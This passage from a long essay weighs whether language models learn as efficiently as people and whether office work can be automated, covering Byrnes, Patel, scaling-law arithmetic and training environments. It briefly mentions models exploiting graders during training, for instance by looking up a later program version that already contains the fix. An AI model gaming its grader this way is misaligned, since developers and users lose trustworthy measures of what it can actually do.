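Sutskever doesn't think evolution fully explains the human advantage. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with a lot of help with both. But people also learn to program quickly and reliably, though their distant ancestors never wrote software. This suggests to him that people have a better way of learning, which he has ideas about but declined to discuss. His view is an expert's impression rather than an experimental result, and it predates the 2026 models. The drop that Singh and colleagues measured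 when they changed a task's hidden conditions is firmer evidence, although they made no comparison with people.

### A learning algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes, who studies the brain to work on AI safety, is more specific about what is missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a general learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can learn it without anyone starting a research project first. Byrnes thinks language models will never work like this, however much training and software developers add.

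A year later he still thought so, but he admitted that it was tricky to predict from this limit what future models will or won't do. That is a weakness, because it makes the limit hard to test.

Byrnes proposes one experiment in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Researchers would train a model on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and ask it hard questions whose answers are not in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. A person with the same books could succeed after some weeks or months.

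Byrnes's reason is that a model produces each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and its weights stay the same while it reads. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. He thinks such a chain of concepts is too long for the layers to work through in one pass. The model could write notes, but it would have to interpret them from scratch at each new word.

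An opponent in the same discussion replies that the model could write itself notes that put a difficult idea in terms its early layers can quickly absorb, and then build on those notes. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing this well. Nobody had tested this at the time. The opponent agrees that models of early 2026 would fail but finds it plausible that further scaling would be enough, and adds that automating AI research may not require learning anything so deep. Most office work may not require it either, as with the analyst's discovery about the leases, which needed no new concept.

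Others doubt that there is a secret algorithm to find. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests that the difference may come from how developers scale and train networks. He proposes training much larger networks, at very high learning rates, on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. So far this is only a proposal, but if it worked, developers could narrow the gap by changing their methods.

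Byrnes and Bouchard both say that general intelligence means being able to learn new things efficiently, that language models can't do this well enough, and that scaling won't fix it. But Bouchard puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, seeing no reason to expect the missing knowledge soon or without warning. Byrnes thinks the missing idea may be fairly simple, so a small group could stumble on it. In 2025 he guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years. He expected superintelligence to follow within two years of the new kind of AI first looking impressive, with perhaps 30 person-years of research or less.

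They disagree about danger for the same reason. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira reports that Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90 per cent and sees the threat as coming from brain-like AI rather than language models. Byrnes agrees that progress could stall, but says that deciding to prepare shouldn't require a guarantee that it won't. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* called its premise "a big sigh of relief", because neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another reader answered that a training run using roughly a human lifetime's worth of computation cost only about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, and that many more people will therefore be able to look for the algorithm.

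Testing today's models can't show how hard an undiscovered idea will be to find. The disagreement matters less than the shared premise for office work in the next few years, because Byrnes also doubted that anyone would succeed within five years.

### Help while the model is working

Byrnes also argues that models borrow ability from the people who use them. He writes that people can found a company and build it up without supernatural help. If they were like current AI, they could do narrow parts of the job, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. His test is for an AI to write a business plan, found a company and reach a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. Very few people could pass that test, so an AI's failure is weak evidence about whether it could do ordinary jobs.

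Sutskever gives a more ordinary example. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first. The model can fix either bug, but the user is the one who notices that it is alternating between them.

People may keep a larger role in mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes an account of the mathematician Terence Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a problem, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. This is one expert's view of a good arrangement, and it leaves open whether models could do more of the creative part.

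Employees borrow in this way too. The analyst's manager told her to write a risk summary, the firm gave her three old ones, and the head of the credit committee presumably sent some drafts back. A fair comparison would record how many minutes colleagues spend instructing, correcting and checking for each acceptable summary, first with a new analyst and then with a model. The time spent on the analyst would fall over the month. If the time spent on the model did not, the firm would still be supplying part of the model's competence.

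### How much of the claim survives

Most of what people know also came from someone else. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes teenagers who learn to drive in thirty hours as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". So we can't conclude that models lack intelligence just because they borrow their ability.

Byrnes answers that humans collectively had nobody to borrow from. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical language without having one around them. He argues that a language model trained without grammatical text would not do the same. One of his readers objects that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2017) trained groups of artificial agents from scratch and saw them develop symbols with interpretable meanings, though these agents were not trained to predict text. In any case, very few employees have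 invented a language or a science, so it would be strange to require this of a model doing their jobs.

The new mathematical proofs are stronger evidence against the claim, at least against the version in which models only retrieve answers, because nobody had written these answers down. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could follow a result such as the one on the unit distance conjecture fairly quickly, using concepts they already had. He compares this to learning a stranger's name, and contrasts it with the years a student spends learning a new field. A reader points out that human discoveries also tend to rearrange familiar ideas around one small new one. Byrnes accepts this for small steps, but notes that over two centuries such work took mathematicians from almost no number theory to some of their deepest theories.

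A narrower claim is easier to defend. Models can combine what they took from people into results that no person had reached, but they still seem to need much more help than people do to learn an unfamiliar skill. They should need the most help where there are few records to learn from and no automatic check on the work, as when the lender negotiates with a struggling borrower.

Whether this will hold for long depends on how many hours of expert work each additional skill takes, which developers are in the best position to know. If it took five hundred lawyers to make one model good at reviewing contracts, and fifty experts to make its successor equally good at something just as unfamiliar, the successor would still be borrowing its ability. But at that rate, the need for experts would soon stop being much of an obstacle.

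## The case that office work can be automated without human-like learning

A third group accepts much of what the sceptics say about how models learn, but thinks it matters little for office work. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, predicted that AI would take over white-collar tasks within five years even if research on better algorithms stalled. Bricken said this would hold even if developers had to spoon-feed the model every task. Douglas didn't expect a stall, but thought existing algorithms were good enough given the right data, and that the cost of training was trivial compared with the salaries paid for the work.

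This argument holds only if training a model that learns slowly on a common task is cheap enough to be worthwhile, and common tasks make up most office work.

### Spreading the cost of training

The Dwarkesh Podcast explains the economics of AI training by imagining a programmer who must read all the public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before becoming competent. Nobody would pay for that education, because the programmer could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can pay to train a model this way because the model can then serve billions of sessions.

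Suppose a developer wants a model to write credit-risk summaries. These figures are illustrative, though industry estimates guided some of them. The developer buys 2,000 practice tasks at $1,500 each and simulated office software for $300,000, then spends $2,400 on computing for each task. That comes to $8.1 million, and quality control raises the total to about $10 million. An analyst might cost a lender $5,000 in salary and colleagues' time while she learns the same skill, and then write 500 summaries before she changes jobs.

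| Learner | Training cost | Summaries written | Training cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $5,000 | 500 | $10 |
| Model | $10 million | 1 million | $10 |
| Model | $10 million | 1 billion | $0.01 |
| Model, for one firm's own format | $10 million | 200 | $50,000 |

The model costs 2,000 times as much to train as the analyst, but by the millionth summary its training cost per summary has fallen to the analyst's. Over a billion summaries, training could cost a hundred times as much and still add only a dollar to each. If each summary also takes $200 of the analyst's time or $2 of computing, and lenders pay the same price for either, the developer recovers its $10 million training cost after about 50,000 summaries.

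A billion credit summaries is unrealistic. A billion is more plausible for a skill that many kinds of work share, such as checking a spreadsheet's totals against a ledger. At the other extreme, nobody would spend $10 million to teach a model one lender's home-made format.

The prices for tasks and software come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI. They report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and that a simulated website or application costs about $20,000 to $300,000. The computing estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, a company that sells practice tasks. It assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. SemiAnalysis reports that developers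 reuse simulated websites for later models.

A rough calculation for the whole economy also favours this position. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, describes nearly 20,000 specific tasks, according to *Job tasks in the EU* (Sostero, 2025). At $10 million each, training for all of them would cost about $200 billion. That is roughly 1 per cent of total annual pay in the US, which Mechanize's launch statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, puts at about $18 trillion. Many O*NET tasks are physical, such as applying fluoride to teeth, and a single description can cover a lot of different work. But even at ten times the price, cost would not rule out this approach for common tasks.

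### Turning an office task into training material

To add a skill to a model's training distribution, a developer first builds a practice environment. For the lender's work, this might contain a spreadsheet program, a ledger and an inbox of messages from invented borrowers. Experts then write tasks for it. Mechanize compares a task to a take-home assessment, with instructions, room to work and a way of scoring the result. Experts may also supply worked examples for the model to imitate, which helps when good solutions are easy to produce but hard to grade.

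Scoring a spreadsheet can be as simple as comparing it with a correct one. For a written summary, an expert writes a rubric that lists separate criteria, such as "notices that March's lease payments are missing". Another model then checks the summary against each criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) favours detailed rubrics because they show which requirements an attempt missed. These scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

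The tasks must be hard but solvable, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. They worried most that models would exploit the grader, for instance by looking up a later version of a program that already contained the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision, and companies find it easier to hire experts than to check their work.

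Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, built an imaginary computer-parts shop to train and test models on customer support. The shop had more than 2,500 records, such as orders and warranties, and 23 software tools. They trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent, where a pass meant satisfying every criterion in the rubric.

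The model also improved on tests from outside the shop. On Toolathlon, whose tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, it went from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent. This helps the case for training skills one by one, because each skill would need less training if some of the benefit carries over from others. But the model still failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks in the shop where it had trained, though it had been through the training tasks only once. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells such training environments. They did not compare theirs with a simpler one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the realism they emphasize.

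### Where training is cheap and where it is expensive

Training is cheapest when many firms have the same task and a program can check the result, as with expense reports and pivot tables. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI labs focus on work that is valuable and easy to measure, and expected demand for training on office workflows to "explode".

It becomes expensive when good work is hard to recognize. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* points out that a grader may not be able to judge whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an early design decision will cause trouble later. At the lender, it might take years to find out whether a summary was right about a borrower.

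Douglas thinks distant results can be easier to judge than the steps leading to them, since anyone can see whether a website works or a business makes money. But a model may rarely reach such results, and each attempt takes longer. Douglas accepts that progress in biology, for example, will partly depend on how fast cells grow.

Developers may also struggle to get records of private work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. However, the estimate is for a future AI that learns at least as efficiently as people do, so it doesn't show that 300 years would be enough for today's methods. Forethought also expects many firms to be reluctant to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. It suggests that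 a developer could train a model for one firm's exclusive use. That would protect the firm's secrets, but the cost of training would be spread over only that firm's work.

### Learning from deployment

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that missing data is the main reason to doubt that laboratories could automate AI research and then quickly build systems that excel at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects an isolated laboratory to produce models that get better at its tests without getting much better at real work.

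Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Programmers have put an enormous amount of their actual work on the internet, but for most other jobs the internet has mainly descriptions and advice. Learning a job from these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Being able to learn from fewer examples would not help if there were no relevant examples at all.

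Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because a laboratory can't reliably grade work it doesn't understand. Reed says that even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that SWE-bench's automatic graders accept. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy. Reed concludes that laboratories will have to put models to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, perhaps taking over one industry at a time.

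This is a stronger argument against sudden superintelligence than against automating office work over several years. Companies already use models in offices, and office work produces a lot of files. One reader of Reed's essay expects deployment in the easier industries to keep supplying data. But the files are incomplete. The lender has all its old summaries but probably no record of how the analyst found the late lease payments.

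Forethought replies that a learning method can transfer even when a trained network doesn't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered each game. A laboratory might use digital tasks to find a better method, then apply it to the lender's files. Reed doubts that a laboratory could tell which method was best without a varied set of real problems. Either way, an AI that needed only the lender's files would be much closer to a human learner, and developers would have less reason to train skills one by one.

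### Whether people are specialists too

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is itself specialized, and that people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but computers play far better, so he seems good only because people in general are bad at chess.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even if they are right, this matters little for office work, because people designed most office tasks for other people.

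Their case for specialized AI is more relevant. They argue that a system with limited resources does worse when it spreads them across unrelated tasks, and that learning one task can interfere with another. If so, a lender might do better with several narrow systems than with one artificial employee. But the wider improvements that Mehta and colleagues measured suggest that this interference isn't always a problem.

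Goldfeder and colleagues still want systems that can learn to surpass people at any human task, instead of having developers work through an endless list of skills. They therefore see specialization as a reason to care more about learning speed. The third position can do without fast learning only if the list of common office tasks is fairly short and changes slowly.

### How much of a job nobody could have trained for

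Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worth doing, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. He says a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgment and knowledge of the context, which vary by person and by day. He agrees that developers should train models once to use common tools such as browsers, but thinks this can't automate even one whole job.

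One possible reply is that most of these situations are new combinations of familiar steps. To find the late lease payments, the analyst compared two totals, looked for the entries that differed and checked their dates. A model could have practised each step at other firms. Mehta and colleagues' results offer some support, since the trained model's gains on Toolathlon were broadest on tasks that resembled its training in structure, even when the subject differed.

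But learning the steps may not be enough. In one of their tests, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. It limited its search to ten results, got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete. It could have searched again, but it didn't detect that there were probably more orders to find. Singh and colleagues' results from giving a small model practice with hidden changes suggest that developers can train models to detect some problems like this, but a list of component skills would leave that ability out.

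No published study seems to directly measure what share of a job can't be trained for in advance. Economists often divide tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones, which need problem-solving, creativity or social skill. This distinction is a poor proxy for that share, because language models can already do plenty of non-routine work. Sostero notes that the European Working Conditions Survey asks workers about repetitive tasks and about "solving unforeseen problems", which is a closer proxy.

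Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that 76 per cent of EU workers surveyed in 2024 said they had opportunities to learn new things. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* reports that occupations differed by up to 62 percentage points on making difficult decisions and 49 on complex tasks, so one figure for all office work would probably mislead. The answers also describe what is new or difficult for the worker. A problem that surprises an analyst at one lender may be common at others, and a developer with those lenders' records could have trained a model to handle it.

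A better study would sample decisions from people's working days, ask experts from other firms whether they had seen anything similar, and record how much each decision mattered. Even a small share of unfamiliar decisions can prevent a model from doing a job alone. If each of Patel's hundred daily judgments independently has a 98 per cent chance of being covered by training, the chance of a day with no unfamiliar judgments is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent coverage, it is about 90 per cent. The model might handle some unfamiliar cases anyway, but if it can't tell which ones it needs help with, someone has to check all its work.

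So models could do most office tasks well before anyone could trust them with a whole job. Patel expects something like this in programming. He would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make them more productive.

Patel also doubts that the supply of new situations is endless. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less, and wonders whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If developers can collect exceptions from many firms and train on them, models should encounter fewer unfamiliar situations. Training would soon cover late lease payments, but a model would still have to learn on the job which of the lender's offices reverses its signs.

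## How much more data models need than people, and why

The analyst has heard and read about 200 million words by the time she starts at the lender. Patel reaches this figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast by assuming about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million over eighteen years of sixteen waking hours a day. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and a token is usually a little shorter than a word. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has taken in about 50,000 times as much language as the analyst, and one trained on 100 trillion has taken in about 500,000 times as much.

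If models need this much data because they learn badly, they may also need a lot of new data for each unfamiliar office task. But if the comparison is unfair, a trained model might need little more data than the analyst did.

### Counting the words

Estimates of how many words a person encounters while growing up are extrapolations, because nobody has counted them over eighteen years. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 50 to 200 million words by age 13, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a range of 100 million to a billion by the same age. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives 350 million for an average person of college age. The ratios below count each token as a word, which overstates them slightly.

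| Words a person has met | Ratio at 10 trillion tokens | Ratio at 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 350 million | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" implies a training set of nearly 200 trillion tokens. Developers of open models have reported smaller training sets, from about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

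Even with the most generous choice, models take in 10,000 times as much data as people. But these totals count everything each learner took in, which may be far more than it needs for a particular skill, such as grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* tracked a small model, Pythia-160M, on a test where it had to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. Its score rose from chance to 74 per cent over about 300 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the amount of language a 13-year-old has encountered.

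Other small models have learned grammar from far less text. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), some models restricted to 100 million words came close to human scores on grammar, although many of the best trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found no syntax test on which models with that little text consistently reached human level, but much of their learning happened within the first 10 million words. In *Baby Scale* (2026), researchers trained small models on the language that individual children had heard. With more data, the models' grammar kept improving, but their grasp of word meanings and knowledge of the world improved much less.

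So models probably use most of the trillions of tokens to learn things other than grammar, including some knowledge that no employee has. As Gwern points out, even a weak model from 2024 could answer a wider range of questions than any living person. The lender doesn't need its analyst to know Finnish tax law or the history of chess openings, so a ratio that includes the tokens used to learn them overstates how much data a model needs for her job, though it is hard to say by how much.

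### How far size alone could go

A popular explanation is that models are still too small. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, while Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a model as large as the brain would need only as much text as a person does.

Patel replies that the known scaling laws rule this out. The usual law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the results with a formula, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

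*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model could remove, the next term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last is the error from its limited training data. The researchers chose *A*, *B*, α and β to fit their results.

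Training costs roughly 6*ND* calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model's size must halve the data. The best split is the one where a small shift either way gains nothing. Raising *N* by 1 per cent shrinks the size term by about α per cent, and cutting *D* by 1 per cent raises the data term by about β per cent. These changes cancel when

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, and together they add up to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β.

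Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow until it equals the old total without making the loss any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that now suffices, then

*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β

and therefore

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten.

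Those constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. They found that the published values fitted poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author of the 2022 work confirmed. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues had already fitted the formula with the two exponents set equal.

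*Skaling*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, showed that model size and data interact, which the Chinchilla law ignores. Its formula allows for this by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power. The derivation above still works, because an infinitely large model only has to keep the same sum. The paper's fits to two sets of training runs give quite different results.

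| Fit | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Equal exponents, 2023 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Re-estimate, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Meta's law, other researchers' runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Meta's law, its own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would reduce the data needed by less than an infinitely large one would. With the 2024 constants, increasing a model from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would cut the data it needs by about a factor of four.

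Patel's conclusion therefore holds when the constants change, but it depends on the model's ratio of training tokens to parameters. The derivation assumes that developers split their budget optimally between the two, which in the 2024 fit means about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens has that ratio. Developers often train smaller models on much more text, sometimes 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model loses far more from being small. By the same arithmetic, an infinitely large model could match it with about 160 times less data, which is still far short of 50,000 times less.

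### What the scaling law leaves out

Extrapolating to an infinitely large model is also about as far as anyone can go. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law's predictions of loss got worse as the gap widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted. Videau and colleagues found that the law's errors were largest where model size and the amount of training data were most out of balance. A brain would be very far out of balance, with about half a million synapses for every word a person has heard or read.

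More importantly, the law describes one way of training on one kind of text, with mostly fresh data, so we can't use it to predict what a different method could do. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied other methods using 200 million tokens of web text, about Patel's estimate for a human upbringing. They let the models reread the text and put no limit on computing power.

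With the standard method, too many passes over the training text or too many parameters eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the details of that text too closely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing by pulling a model's weights towards zero, and larger models again did better than smaller ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Extrapolated to unlimited model size and number of models, the best combination would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method.

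In March 2026, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency in *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Its group of models, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. A later method in the same setting, which trains each model partly on the previous model's predictions, raised the gain to about 12.9-fold.

Rewriting the training data also helps. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document 32 times, which reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.48. When Llama instead wrote short explanations linking each part of a document to the next, the factor rose to 1.80. Some of the gain may come from the enormous dataset Llama was itself trained on. The researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because the benefit was greater when the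 model being trained was more capable.

These savings can't be read as a trend, because the experiments had different baselines and used tiny amounts of text. But they show that the amount of data a model needs depends partly on developers' choices. Web text has been plentiful, so developers had little reason to use less of it, but it now grows by about 3 per cent a year while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, though they may improve more now that researchers have begun to try. Still, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take almost five successive tenfold improvements, and so far there has been roughly one.

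Gwern thinks a larger jump is possible. People forget almost everything they read, whereas a model can often recite a page after seeing it once, and Gwern suspects that this easy memorizing keeps models from finding the rule behind the examples. In an effect known as grokking, a small network learning arithmetic first memorizes its exercises and fails on new ones. Much later, if training continues, it may switch to a method that works on all of them. Gwern proposes training very large models on small datasets to bring about the same switch. The results with heavy weight decay offer some support for this, but one would expect ordinary progress to reduce the data needed by five or ten times too. Gwern would look for a change in the exponent on hard problems, meaning that each increase in data helps more than it used to.

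### What people start with

Evolution may count as part of a person's training. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *how does the human brain compare to deep learning* suggests that the brain is mostly a product of evolution, and that learning within a lifetime is more like the extra training developers give to a finished model.

Patel answers that the genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each (Patel's figure is 3 gigabytes), and only 1 or 2 per cent of it codes for proteins. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the whole genome were used only to set synapse strengths, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

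This rules out inherited weights, but evolution could have passed down a good way of learning, which takes much less room. Patel thinks it did, in the form of the goals and settings that guide learning. A short recipe can also speed up later learning. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each produced by a simple hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. It also beat a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

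Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) describes a related experiment at Tel Aviv University and Stanford. One model invented sequences of symbols and a second learned to predict them. The second model got better at predicting language, music and DNA without having seen any of them. The researchers stress that the method can't teach facts about the world.

The programs behind such exercises are short, so the size of the genome doesn't rule out something similar in people. But a 1.6-fold speed-up leaves most of the gap unexplained, and human babies don't seem especially well prepared. Gwern notes that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a child can't crawl for the first 5,000 hours.

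Others say the comparison leaves out nearly everything a child experiences, because it counts only words and not the sights, sounds and touch that come with them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had delivered about 57 times as much data as a large text corpus contained. A later calculation used lower signal rates, measured in animal eyes, and the larger corpora of 2026. By that calculation, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered 4 to 15 times as much data as the corpus, depending on whether the text is counted as stored or as compressed. Patel puts a whole childhood of sensory experience at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

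The estimates vary so much because most of what people see is predictable. Someone who looks at the same office for an hour receives a huge amount of raw data but learns very little from it, so Gwern considers the raw data rate meaningless.

People who lack a sense provide a better test than these calculations. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else at things that don't require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in well under 200 million words and are just as intelligent. This is strong evidence against the idea that the quantity of sensory data makes people smart. Contact with the world may still matter, though, since blind children still handle objects and learn what happens when they drop them.

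That sort of contact gives people expectations, and one experiment measured how much these help. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that worked the same way but gave misleading visual cues or none. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

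| What the version changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hid where one could walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, and no two platforms looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
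| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues were missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players did. In the hardest version in the table, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many players gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that the 20-minute figure understates the difficulty.

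Familiar visual cues therefore made people about eleven times faster. The researchers also used a smaller game to test a learning program that started with no knowledge of these cues, and disguising the game hardly affected the program. People took about twice as many actions on the disguised version but still needed roughly 600 times fewer than the program. Some of the remaining advantage came from other prior knowledge, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a figure left. The experiment can't show how much came from this knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

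In a 2021 project, researchers wrote general assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a program by hand, and it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. Byrnes objects that the program wasn't a deep learning system, so it can't show that deep learning would do as well. Someone replied that it still suggests much of the human advantage lies in what people already know. Both points seem right. Knowing what to expect helps a great deal, but a system must either be given those expectations or learn them, and current models learn theirs from trillions of tokens.

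### Practising in the imagination, and choosing what to practise

The analyst can also learn by imagining things that haven't happened. Before a difficult call with a borrower, she might go over what he is likely to say and how she would answer. Some AI systems do something similar by learning to predict how their surroundings will respond to what they do, then practising on those predictions.

EfficientZero V2, which plays Atari games, combines such predictions with planning. After about two hours of actual play per game, its median score over 26 games was above the human benchmark. It beat the benchmark on 15 of the games but did very badly on some that need long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored about 100 points to the human's 70,000. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the real game during training.

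Byrnes accepts that this is useful but doesn't think it makes the comparison with people any closer. A person who plays chess in her head isn't paying attention to much else, so imagined games take up part of her waking life. The program may play millions of imagined games in addition to its real experience. A reader suggested that people might run most such simulations unconsciously and very fast, which Byrnes finds implausible.

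The objection matters less for an employer than for a theory of the brain. The lender has few real cases but can buy as much computing power as it likes, and Byrnes agrees that the method helps in that situation. The harder problem is building a model of the office good enough to practise in. A struggling borrower may be less predictable than an Atari game, which responds to each move in a fixed way. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a model that covers as broad a range as language models do, and developers have so far preferred tasks where they can cheaply run the real software.

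Driving shows how hard it is to establish what models lack that people have. A teenager needs perhaps 20 hours of practice to learn. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier life. Byrnes imagines giving an algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive this way, because otherwise someone would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did.

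One opponent of this view blames the gap on the small computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. The opponent gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied driving, could match a human driver. Even if that is right, the model would need far more driving than the 20 hours a person takes to learn.

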